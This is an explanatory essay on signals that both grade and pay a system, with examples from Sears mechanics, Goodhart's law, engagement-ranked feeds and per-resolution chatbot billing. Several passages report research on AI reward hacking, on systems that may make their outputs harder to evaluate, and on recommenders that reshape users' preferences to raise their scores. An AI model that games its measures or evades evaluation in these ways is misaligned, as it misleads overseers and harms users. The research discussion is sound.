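# When one signal both defines correctness and pays for the system that produces it

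## How one signal comes to both grade and pay

Many organisations learn whether their work was good from the same event that pays them for it. The car-repair shops of the American department store chain Sears worked this way until 1992. Sears paid its mechanics according to the profit on repairs that customers authorised, so a customer's approval served as the test of whether the car needed the repair and also increased the mechanic's pay. Most drivers cannot tell a worn part from a sound one. In *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, Gibbons (2001) recounts that mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary repairs. Sears abolished the commission after California officials prepared to close the business throughout the state.

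The *truth channel* is the path by which a system, or the people running it, learn whether an output was right. The *funding channel* is the path by which outputs bring in revenue, pay, reward or anything else the system needs to continue. A single measurement that serves as both is a *coupled signal*, as the customer's authorisation was at Sears. An *independent check* is a measurement of correctness whose result does not change the income of whoever makes it or of the system it judges. An engineer on a flat fee who strips down a sample of repaired cars provides an independent check, as long as nobody uses the findings to set the mechanics' pay. This condition matters because findings that affect wages become part of the funding channel and give the mechanics a reason to try to influence the engineer.

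### A test for coupling

A signal is fully coupled when nothing else would reveal that it was wrong and correcting it would cost the operator income. At Sears, for example, an unnecessary repair looked the same as a necessary one in the shop's accounts, and the shop lost income on every repair it declined to sell.

Many faulty measurements fail only half of this test. A factory whose only thermometer reads two degrees low has nothing to expose the error, but it loses nothing by replacing the thermometer, so the fault lasts only until somebody happens to notice it. A contractor who pads an hourly bill would lose income by stopping, but the client can compare the bill with the entry log at the gate.

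The answers can also differ between levels of one organisation. At Wells Fargo, branch managers worked under sales goals that head office checked daily, and some of them opened accounts without customers' knowledge. Holmstrom's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2018), uses the case to show how people manipulate a performance measure. The number of new accounts determined both a branch manager's grade and bonus. The bank as a whole could also look at revenue, and the fake accounts brought in only about $2.6 million because nobody used them. Yet the bank fixed the problem only after a scandal, $185 million in penalties and the departure of thousands of employees. A second measurement therefore helps only if someone with the power to act looks at it.

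### Goodhart's law and conflicts of interest

Goodhart's law is the best-known warning about such measures. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later popularised the usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is about a *proxy*, a quantity people measure instead of the one that matters.

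*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of rational agents, lists four ways that optimising a proxy can fail to achieve the goal, taken from David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. The mildest is regressional. The proxy and the goal correlate imperfectly, so choosing the highest proxy partly means choosing the largest error. A basketball team that drafts on height alone gets tall players rather than the best ones. In the extremal case, strong optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where its correlation with the goal no longer holds. In the causal case, the proxy and the goal share a cause, and raising the proxy does nothing for the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example with a reward model, which learns to predict how people would rate an AI system's answers and provides the score used to train that system. If informative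 answers tend to be long, the reward model may learn to favour length, and selecting for its score then yields longer answers that are no better. In the adversarial case, the system being measured actively manipulates the proxy.

How much harm follows depends on how the error is distributed and how it relates to the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the proxy as M = G + ξ, the goal plus a discrepancy. They model optimisation as keeping only the cases in which M exceeds a threshold, and study how the expected value of G changes as the threshold rises. If G and ξ both follow normal distributions and G varies more than ξ, the expected goal keeps rising. When the two are independent and G has twice the variance of ξ, it is about two-thirds of the threshold once the threshold is high. They call this outcome benign because the goal keeps improving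 even though the correlation between proxy and goal among the remaining cases falls towards zero. In the weak version, the goal levels off below its maximum. They also construct an example of the strong version, in which extreme errors are fairly common and large errors occur with small values of the goal, so pushing the proxy up drives the goal towards its minimum.

An operator who sees only M cannot tell which of these situations it is in without some measure of G. Coupling differs in this way from Goodhart's law, under which a proxy can degrade under pressure while another measure remains available. The experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* kept a separate "gold" score alongside the proxy, so the researchers could see when a higher proxy score brought no real gain. A coupled system lacks that second measure, and an operator who bought one would earn less by acting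 on it. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several proxies for the same goal. That seems right, but it requires someone to collect the other proxies, and the proxies' errors must not all have the same source.

A coupled signal differs from an ordinary conflict of interest, in which the payment and the judgement are separate. A company pays the auditor who certifies its accounts, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient, but a regulator or a court can still compare the auditor's written opinion with what later happened to the company. With a coupled signal the payment is itself the verdict, so nobody could have compared the Sears customers' judgement with their payment.

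### Why people build coupled systems

Coupling has practical advantages. The signal costs little to collect because it is a by-product of doing business. A repair shop has to ask for authorisation anyway, and a social media company that ranks posts by clicks has to log the clicks anyway. The signal also scales because each new output brings its own verdict, whereas more inspections would require more inspectors. It also finances itself. When token holders vote to settle a disputed fact, for example, the same vote pays them, so no outside budget for judges is needed.

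Separate judgement costs money and time. According to Gibbons, Lincoln Electric, a manufacturer famous for its piece rates, bases about half of a worker's pay on a supervisor's opinion of the worker's cooperation, innovation and dependability. Supervisors have to watch workers closely enough to form those opinions. The rating gives the firm a second measure of performance, but it isn't an independent check in the sense above, because it also affects the worker's pay.

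A coupled signal works well while it agrees with its target. Gibbons cites the economist Edward Lazear's study of a firm that installed car windshields. When the firm switched from salaries to piece rates, output rose, partly because people worked harder and partly because the new terms attracted workers who stood to gain from them. A count of fitted windshields captures most of what the firm wants from an installer. Gibbons adds that not all jobs are so narrow or so easy to monitor, and in broader jobs pay starts to change which parts of the work get done.

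### Paying for one task out of several

The standard treatment of that change is Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. Their model has a principal, who wants work done, and an agent, who does it. Most earlier models gave the agent a single task, which left only the question of how hard to push. Here the agent divides effort among several tasks, t₁, t₂ and so on, at a private cost C. The work brings the principal a benefit B, which may be impossible to observe, and it produces noisy measurements. Pay consists of a fixed sum plus a rate αᵢ on each measurement. In the simplest case, where each measurement is just the effort on one task plus noise, the agent raises each effort until the last unit costs as much as it earns:

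αᵢ = ∂C/∂tᵢ

Pay therefore directs the agent's attention as well as motivating work.

The dispute over paying teachers by test scores illustrates the problem. Tests measure basic skills (t₁) but miss higher-order thinking (t₂). If the two compete for the teacher's time, paying more for scores pulls effort away from t₂. The best rate of pay for scores is B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂, scaled down for the risk that noisy scores impose on the teacher. B₁ and B₂ are the marginal values of the two kinds of teaching, C₁₂ is how much more work on one raises the marginal cost of the other, and C₂₂ is how fast the marginal cost of t₂ rises. If the tasks compete strongly enough, the best rate is zero or negative, even though basic skills are valuable and even if the test measures them perfectly.

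A sharper result concerns a homeowner who hires a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless if the contractor gives no attention to either. If the homeowner offers a bonus for punctuality, the contractor puts all attention into the schedule and the job is worth nothing. On a fixed wage, the contractor does not mind how the hours are split and will follow the homeowner's wishes. A fixed wage therefore beats every bonus, even when the contractor is indifferent to risk. The proof assumes that the contractor will do a fair amount of work without extra pay. It also assumes a separate source of money for the wage, which a system paid only through its own signal does not have.

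In the teacher example, the test accurately measures what it covers but leaves something out. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, considers the more general case in which an agent's pay is based on something other than the principal's objective. It shows that such pay generally fails to bring out the best effort, even from an agent who does not mind risk. In Holmstrom's simple version, measured output is e₁ + e₂, but the principal values only e₁, and e₂ is manipulation. The more strongly the principal ties pay to measured output, the more manipulation the principal pays for. In the Atlanta public schools, for example, investigators found cheating on a 2009 test in 44 of 56 schools and found 178 teachers and principals guilty of correcting pupils' answers.

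Gibbons turns this into a formula. Let one list of weights, f, give the contribution of each activity to true value, and another, g, give its contribution to the measure. With the simple quadratic cost used below, the agent's effort follows g, and the best rate of pay on the measure is

(|f| / |g|) · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two lists treated as arrows. If the arrows nearly coincide, paying on the measure is useful. If they stand at right angles, it is useless. Gibbons credits Baker with drawing out a consequence that people often miss, which is that a high correlation between measure and value does not make the measure a good one to pay on. A division's earnings and the firm's share price may move together because both follow the business cycle, while pay based on earnings still leads managers to neglect the long run.

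The same reasoning applies to AI training, where the reward model acts as the pay contract. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) traces this reading to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield in 2019. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, formalize it with a parameter λ, the share of a model's behaviour driven by the evaluation rather than by goals the model has absorbed. A dimension of quality that the evaluation misses gets only 1 − λ of its proper weight, or a fifth at λ = 0.8. A dimension that the evaluation overrates gets too much effort, and their example is an assistant whose human raters cannot easily tell an uncomfortable truth from a pleasing error. Their theorem shows that a distortion exists under their assumptions, but its size in any real system has to be measured, and they leave the experiments to future work. They also conjecture,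 with a partial argument, that beyond some level of capability a system will start working to make its outputs harder to evaluate, in which case even a second measurement that works at first could become less effective.

### A worked example

Suppose a system that answers questions puts effort a into accuracy and effort b into appeal, where neither can be negative. This effort costs (a² + b²)/2. Users respond to both accuracy and appeal, but more strongly to appeal, so the signal that brings in money is a + 2b. Appeal also leads people to trust wrong answers, so the true value of the answers is a − 0.6b.

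If income follows the signal, the system maximises a + 2b − (a² + b²)/2. An extra unit of accuracy earns 1 and costs a, so effort stops at a = 1. An extra unit of appeal earns 2 and costs b, so effort stops at b = 2. The signal is then 1 + 4 = 5, and true value is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. If income followed true value, accuracy would stay at 1 and appeal would drop to zero, since each unit of appeal would lose money. The table adds an intermediate case in which income still follows the signal but the operator caps appeal at 1.

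| Arrangement | Accuracy | Appeal | Signal | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income follows the signal | 1 | 2 | 5 | −0.2 |
| Income follows the signal, appeal capped | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.4 |
| Income follows true value | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Weaker incentives reduce the harm in the first arrangement but do not remove it. If the operator passes on only a fraction k of the signal as reward, the system chooses a = k and b = 2k, and true value is −0.2k, which is negative at every positive rate. Gibbons's formula puts the best rate at −0.04, because the two arrows are about 94 degrees apart. If efforts cannot go below zero, this amounts to not paying on the signal at all. The example is harsher than the model of Wang and Huang, who assume that every dimension of quality has some positive value. Under that assumption, a distorted system produces less value than it could but never does net harm.

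The signal could easily have passed a test before anyone based payment on it. If nobody in an early period had tried to make answers appealing, and answers had differed only in accuracy, the signal and the true value would both have equalled *a*. They diverged because payment gave the system a reason to supply appeal.

An operator who corrects the system by moving from the first row of the table to the last raises true value from −0.2 to 1, but the signal falls from 5 to 1. To anyone who watches only the signal, the correction looks like an 80 per cent decline. Even a cautious trial of the cap would cut both revenue and the operator's only measure of quality by 40 per cent, and the data would not show the 0.6 gain in true value. If each point of signal brings in one unit of money, the full correction also cuts the operator's surplus after the cost of effort from 2.5 to 0.5, while a competitor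 that left its own system alone would still earn 2.5.

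## Social media feeds ranked by engagement

A social media feed is a list of posts that software chooses and orders for one user. Most large platforms order it mainly by predicted *engagement*, meaning observable use of the service, such as clicks, likes, replies, watch time and return visits. On a platform that sells advertising, engagement is a coupled signal. When a user stays to watch a video, the company takes this as evidence that the video was a good choice and can also show that user more ads.

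### How platforms rank a feed

When a user opens the app, the system collects candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. A machine-learning model estimates the chance that this user will like each post, reply to it, share it and so on. The system multiplies each estimate by a weight, adds the results into a score and puts the posts with the highest scores at the top. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, give TikTok's formula from leaked documents:

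P(like)·w₁ + P(comment)·w₂ + E(playtime)·w₃ + P(play)·w₄

P is a predicted probability, E(playtime) is the expected viewing time and each w is a weight. Employees usually set the weights themselves, using experiments, user surveys and judgement.

The weights given to likes, replies and other engagement decide which kinds of post rank highest. When Twitter published part of its code in March 2023, Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, found the weights in an accompanying file. *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reports his findings. A like counted half as much as a retweet, a reply as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author answered as much as 75. Suppose a user has a 10 per cent chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1 per cent chance of replying to it. Counted in retweets, the photo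 scores 0.05 + 0.27 = 0.32. A provocative political post with a 2 per cent chance of a like and a 3 per cent chance of a reply scores 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82 and ranks above the photo, even if the reply would be furious. *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, points out that the formula also counted predicted negative feedback, such as a click on "not interested", heavily against a post.

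The system logs how users respond to the posts it shows them, and the company trains the next version of the model on that log. A like becomes a positive example, and a post the user scrolled past becomes a negative one. The log has no responses to posts the system never showed, so if the model scores some kind of post too low, the log holds little evidence to correct the error.

Advertising money enters this loop through the feed, where ads appear between posts and a longer visit leaves room for more of them. On X (formerly Twitter, renamed in July 2023), ads and ordinary posts now go through the same software. X released new ranking code on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), after its owner Elon Musk promised to publish the code behind both ads and posts. X says that a model derived from the language model Grok predicts engagement, and that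 it has removed every hand-built feature and most rules of thumb. X's May 2026 version lists ads among the sources of candidates for the feed and adds brand-safety signals, which help keep ads away from posts that advertisers would not want beside them.

Money also affects which changes to the ranking are kept. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop that included staff from seven platforms. A change to the formula typically has to pass a one- or two-week test on measures such as clicks. Teams also compare users who have the new features with a group that does not, over 6 to 12 months. The company as a whole pursues goals such as daily users and revenue. A change that made users better off but shortened their visits could therefore fail even if nobody had set out to put profit first.

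Engagement carries information about what brings people back. Cunningham and colleagues report that in 2020 Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed, and over three months their time on the service fell by 20 per cent and 10 per cent respectively. Twitter kept one group of users on a chronological feed from 2016, and they saw about 38 per cent fewer posts a day. These comparisons are between chronological feeds and the companies' full ranking systems, which also include quality scores and other terms, so the differences can't be attributed to engagement prediction alone.

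### When engagement matches what users want

People can spend a long time on things they would rather have skipped. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as two selves. The impulsive self continues to the next item whenever the current one hooks it. The reflective self decides whether to visit at all and whether to leave when the impulsive self isn't hooked, and they treat its preferences as the user's real ones. Each item is worth v on average to the reflective self, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. An item hooks the impulsive self with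 probability p, which they call moreishness.

A visit then has two phases. The reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that, the impulsive self holds the user for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which wastes W. Adding the phases gives

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

engagement = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

provided that utility is not negative, since otherwise the user stays away. Higher moreishness raises engagement and lowers utility. The table takes v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5 and changes only p.

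| Moreishness p | Items viewed per visit | Utility per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| above 0.8 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

A platform that moved down this table would see engagement triple and then collapse. If it raised q and v instead, engagement would also grow, but users would be better off. The platform can't distinguish these cases by visit length alone. Value and moreishness can also rise together. If v = 3 + 2p, for example, utility climbs from 4 to a peak of 5 at p = 0.5, but engagement keeps growing until p is about 0.88, where the user views nine or ten items and gains nothing.

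Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is not the best for the user, one of two things must be true of it. Either it is more moreish, or it holds the reflective self for longer with less value per item, like a long series of instructional videos where a short one would have done. They also show when maximising engagement does little harm. If moreishness never exceeds a small number a, and the value of all content lies within b of some level v₀, the user loses at most

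2bT + a(v₀ + b)/(1 − a)

where T is the engagement that the best content for the user would produce. With a = 0.05, b = 0.1, v₀ = 3 and T = 2, the loss is at most 0.56, compared with a best possible utility of about 4.

The platform in this model aims only to make users happy, not to profit, but it fails because it treats their behaviour as their preference. Giving up advertising would therefore not repair a feed's truth channel, although advertising gives a company a reason to leave it unrepaired. A modest number of survey answers could help, because reported satisfaction eventually rises with the length of a visit if q is greater than p, and eventually falls if p is greater than q.

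### What Twitter users said about their own feeds

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 806 Twitter users in the United States, recruited through a crowd-working site in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated both sets in random order. Their answers had no effect on Twitter's income, so the survey was an independent check on the ranking.

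The table gives the difference between the engagement-ranked tweets and the chronological ones, in standard deviations of the chronological feed.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | not asked | +0.24 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

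Participants also felt worse about the other political side after reading the engagement-ranked tweets, by 0.17 standard deviations. Twitter's internal experiments had found that engagement ranking makes people spend more time on the service. Yet participants only slightly preferred the tweets it chose overall, and they liked the political tweets it chose less than those in a chronological list.

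In an exploratory step, Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's stated preference. Anger and partisanship fell, mostly because tweets from the other side and tweets attacking the reader's own side dropped out. Hostility towards the other side stayed at about the same level. Users' stated preferences are better evidence of their own satisfaction than their clicks are, but they don't measure what is good for public debate.

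The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and the audit covered a single point in time. But Facebook's staff had found related patterns. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 internal analysis in which posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to count as low quality under Facebook's own scoring system. Facebook had also given every emoji reaction five times the weight of a like. *Choosing the Right Weights* recounts that internal evidence linked the weight on the angry reaction to more misinformation and toxicity. European political parties told Facebook that its ranking had pushed them towards more negative messages. In 2021 the company stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts.

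### How a feed can change the users who grade it

A system graded on how well it predicts clicks can improve its grade by making better predictions or by making its users easier to predict. For instance, a news site that runs inflammatory stories may drive moderate readers away, and its predictions then improve because the remaining readers are more alike. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies how the training method determines whether a system improves its grade by making users more predictable.

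In one of their tests, a program had to predict two random numbers that averaged zero, so its best guess was zero for both. The researchers built in a loophole by making one number easier to predict on the next step if the program guessed above 0.5 for the other. Ordinary training did not teach the program to use the loophole because it corrected each guess only for its immediate error. The researchers then added an outer loop, which trained many copies of the program and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Programs trained with this loop could exploit the loophole heavily. In a simulated news feed, the outer loop also produced earlier and larger drift in users' interests. The researchers tried moving each program between separate groups of users, so that it could not benefit later from changing any one group. This removed the problem in the simple tests but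 did not work well in the simulated feed.

A platform that runs several ranking systems for weeks and keeps the one that gets the most engagement has a similar outer loop. It could therefore end up selecting systems that change its users, even if it trained each system only to predict the next click.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to measure how recommenders change users' tastes. They simulated users whose tastes moved with what they saw. A recommender trained for long-run engagement pushed those tastes towards a single point, and a short-sighted one did the same to a lesser degree. Because tastes also change on their own, the researchers used the way they would move under random recommendations as a baseline. Their measure is the engagement that the chosen items received minus what the same items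 would have received from users with the baseline tastes. On this measure, the long-run recommender did 35 per cent worse than the short-sighted one. The short-sighted one did 40 per cent worse than a third recommender, which the researchers had penalised for shifting tastes and which still produced engagement.

A survey offers little protection against this kind of change. Someone whose tastes have moved to fit the feed can honestly report liking it.

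Carroll and colleagues stressed that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) provided causal evidence from a controlled experiment that rewarding engagement and personalising the ranking together polarise an audience. On real platforms, the measured effects of ranking on broad attitudes have been small, typically below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. These platform experiments change the feed for individual users, so they miss any effect ranking has by changing what publishers and politicians post.

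### Surveys as a second measure

The most direct way to judge a feed by something other than the engagement that brings in revenue is to ask a random sample of users about particular posts. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe already did this. Because few people answer, the companies train a model to predict everyone else's answers and add the prediction to the ranking formula. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means the predictions accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation. Several participants had also found that users answered "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" differently.

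Adding even a weak second measure to engagement can change what people see. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether users would call them worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this.

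In January 2026, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, described a model that uses survey answers to recommend Reels, its short videos. PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026) reports that the company asked randomly chosen viewers, "How well does this video match your interests?" on a five-point scale. The earlier signals had identified what users wanted to see with a precision of 48.3 per cent. Lakhani's *Meta's New Reels Algorithm Prioritises "True Interest" Over Engagement* (2026) gives 63.2 per cent for the survey model, whereas Social Media Today reports a rise to more than 70 per cent. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that the model raised engagement, retention and satisfaction.

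If so, the old ranking was producing less satisfaction and less income than it could have, and the added income covered the cost of correcting it. But companies are most likely to launch and publicise the surveys that turn out this way. A survey that improved satisfaction but cut watch time would be less likely to pass the tests described above, so Meta's result is poor evidence of how an average survey would affect revenue.

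### Inferring value from behaviour

Platforms have much more data on behaviour than from surveys, and some behaviours reveal more than others about what users value. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) used this idea to build a ranking target at Twitter, fitted to data from millions of users. They treated value as a hidden yes-or-no variable V and aimed to rank posts by P(V = 1 | behaviours), the probability that a user values a post given everything they did with it.

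To infer whether a user values a tweet, which cannot be observed directly, the model needs one behaviour with a known meaning, called an anchor. The researchers chose the "See less often" button, assuming that a user who clicks it almost certainly does not value the tweet. The model then estimated from the data how much the other behaviours reveal. A retweet was stronger evidence of value than a reply, and a reply was stronger evidence than a click. By contrast, Twitter's 2023 formula gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a predicted retweet. The two rankings are not strictly comparable, because a weight in the formula may also compensate for how rare a behaviour is.

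Milli, Belli and Hardt chose not to report engagement results because engagement can't validate a measure meant to replace it. That is consistent, but it leaves open how much their measure would cost the platform. Their method also still relies partly on engagement. To estimate one of the quantities it needs, they compared randomly chosen recommendations with ones chosen by an algorithm, and assumed that the algorithm's choices had more value. They warn that if the algorithm was built to get clicks, people may click more on its choices for reasons unrelated to value.

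*Choosing the Right Weights* keeps the ordinary weighted sum and examines how to set the weights. It calls a behaviour value-faithful if users do it more with posts they value than with posts they don't. A faithful behaviour may still be hard to predict because it's rare. When producers don't try to game the ranking, the best weight for users is proportional to faithfulness divided by the variance of the prediction error. If likes have a faithfulness of 0.4 and an error variance of 0.4, and clicks have 0.1 and 0.05, likes get a weight of 1 and clicks get 2. Likes get the smaller weight, despite being more faithful, because the model predicts them less accurately.

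The paper applies the rule to about 70 million web links shared on Facebook. The resulting weights gave users more value than weights that ignored prediction error. They also reduced misinformation and favoured better sites, although the calculation included neither aim. Because the analysis used past data, it could not show whether the weights would have changed how much people used Facebook.

In a live test, *Choice of Implicit Signal Matters* (2022) compared podcast recommenders trained on subscriptions with others trained on plays. The choice of signal substantially changed what users listened to. Optimising for plays could work against their aspirations, such as taking up shows they had meant to try. Both signals measure engagement, so a platform can get closer to what people want while still using behavioural data.

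### Short tests and long-run retention

Defenders of engagement ranking can argue that a platform depends on users returning in the long run, so a company that looks far enough ahead has good reason to satisfy them. Some of the best evidence for this comes from quality scores, which platforms assign to posts regardless of who sees them. Cunningham and colleagues describe a YouTube change that demoted videos classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and grown past that of a comparison group. Facebook ran the opposite experiment, removing some quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. These users saw about 0.4 per cent more posts after a month, but after two years they were less active than other users.

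In both cases, an ordinary launch test of one or two weeks would probably have favoured the worse feed. Part of the gap between engagement and value therefore depends on how long the company waits before it measures the result.

Optimising for long-term engagement doesn't entirely close the gap between engagement and utility. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, users come back as long as a visit is no worse than staying away, so perfect retention is compatible with a utility of zero. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform that shows two items at a time, chosen from popular items that most people quite like and niche items that a few people love. When those few are rare enough, the platform maximises engagement by never showing a niche item, however far ahead it looks. An alternative policy shows one of each until the user's choices suggest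 no taste for the niche. For a platform that cares only about the present, this lowers engagement by 10.6 per cent and raises utility by 29.3 per cent. With a discount factor of 0.99, meaning that each period counts for 99 per cent of the one before, it lowers engagement by 0.12 per cent and raises utility by 53.4 per cent. A company that accepts no loss of engagement would still refuse the policy.

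A more practical weakness of giving users controls over ranking is that few people use them. In *Commonwealth of Massachusetts v. Meta Platforms* (2023), court papers quoted an internal Meta document on a setting that hides the number of likes. When users had to turn it on, 0.72 per cent did so. When it was on by default, 35 per cent left it on. Low use of a control is therefore weak evidence of how many people would be content with its effect. Feedback from the few who do respond can still help other users. Cunningham and colleagues report that Facebook trained a model on clicks on the X that dismisses a post, and that using the model in ranking raised the share of posts that users called worth their time by 3.3 per cent and cut viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10 per cent.

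### A field experiment without the platforms' help

Most of these figures come from the companies. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) avoided relying on company figures by using a browser extension that rearranged Facebook, Reddit and X feeds on people's desktop computers. From September 2024 to February 2025, they randomly assigned 9,386 users to the normal ranking or one of five alternatives. Some promoted posts that a classifier rated as compassionate or well reasoned, and one added news from credible outlets.

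Across all five, hostility between supporters of the two main American parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* compares this with the gap's average growth of 0.6 points a year over four decades. Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X.

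The team's main claim is that platforms could reduce polarisation without losing engagement. Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, objects that engagement fell on two of the three platforms, X being the exception. He speculates that X's ranking had favoured provocative posts so heavily that users found the alternatives a relief. The team says it doesn't know why X differed.

Participants also reported a slightly worse experience, by 0.038 standard deviations. The team suggests this may be because it never tested the rankings on users beforehand, or because news about political opponents is unpleasant to read. A platform that judged these rankings by user satisfaction alone would have considered them a small failure. The team expects larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking, since the extension did not work on phones and gave publishers no reason to change what they post.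 Several members are now building similar feeds for users of Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders supply the ranking.

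## Support chatbots billed per resolved conversation

Companies that sell customer-support chatbots often treat a customer who leaves the conversation as evidence of a good answer, and charge for it. The software company Intercom sells one such chatbot, Fin, to businesses, whose customers then ask it questions. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* puts Fin's volume at almost 2 million resolved customer issues a week.

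Charging for each result is known as outcome pricing. According to *Teaming Up with AI*, a 2026 paper on contracts for AI agents, payment by the amount of text gives a provider a reason to make its agent wordy, and a flat subscription gives it a reason to save money on quality. The paper considers payment tied to measurable results, such as a fee for each successful hire, as a remedy. This can only work if someone can tell when the result has occurred.

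### How Fin counts a resolution

Intercom charges $0.99 per outcome for its support chatbot, Fin. Under Fin's billing terms, one kind of outcome is a resolution, which can be confirmed or assumed. In a confirmed resolution, the customer replies that the answer helped. In an assumed resolution, the customer gets an answer, asks for nothing more and stays silent for 24 hours. The terms specify that the buyer pays $0.99 even if a customer is frustrated with Fin's answer and just leaves.

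Intercom also advertises Fin by its resolution rate, the percentage of conversations it resolves without human involvement. VentureBeat reports an average of 67 per cent across Fin's customers, up from 23 per cent at launch. A silent exit therefore adds to both the invoice and the resolution rate that buyers use to judge the product, which makes it a coupled signal. Intercom also charges when Fin hands a conversation to staff at the end of a procedure, if the buyer has set it up that way, but these handoffs don't raise the resolution rate.

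### An invented example

As an invented example, suppose Fin answers 1,000 conversations in a month. It helps 600 customers, 150 leave without getting help or saying so, and 250 ask for a person. Intercom counts the first two groups as resolved, so it reports 750 resolutions, or 75 per cent, and charges $742.50, excluding a small monthly fee. The true rate is 60 per cent, and the buyer pays about $1.24 for each customer Fin helped.

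The table shows what happens to the rate and the bill if Intercom changes the chatbot.

| Change to the chatbot | Customers it helps | Reported rate | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 75% | $742.50 |
| It passes 100 of the silent failures to a person | 600 | 65% | $643.50 |
| It helps 100 of the silent failures itself | 700 | 75% | $742.50 |
| It helps 100 of the customers who asked for a person | 700 | 85% | $841.50 |
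| It makes a person harder to reach, and 100 customers give up | 600 | 85% | $841.50 |

Passing silent failures to staff helps customers, but Intercom loses $99 in fees and its advertised resolution rate falls by ten points. Intercom earns nothing extra by solving those customers' problems itself, because it was already charging for them. The fee does reward Intercom for helping customers who would otherwise have asked for a person, but Intercom earns the same amount if it wears them down until they leave.

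### Protections in the contract

Several of Fin's terms limit charges for unresolved conversations. If the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom removes the charge, even in a later billing period. Escalation is free when the customer asks for a person or Fin detects frustration. If Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer never replies, there is no charge.

The refund applies only if the customer returns to the same conversation. If they give up and telephone instead, the charge stands. In a survey of 3,566 customers by the research firm Gartner (2026), only 27 per cent said they would be willing to try a chatbot again after a bad experience. This suggests that many failures never trigger a refund, though the figure is not an estimate of how often the refund applies, because some of the others might still reopen the chat to demand a person.

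Free escalation also has an exception. *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, an Intercom help article by Sher, describes a setting that makes Fin collect information from the customer before a handoff. If a customer asks for a person but stops replying before giving that information, Intercom still charges for a resolution.

The rule on clarifying questions is fair to the buyer, but it makes asking riskier for Intercom than guessing. Intercom earns $0.99 if the customer leaves after a wrong answer, but nothing if the customer leaves after a question. Even so, Fin's product page presents guessing as a fault and advertises its newer model, Apex 2.0, as asking for clarification instead.

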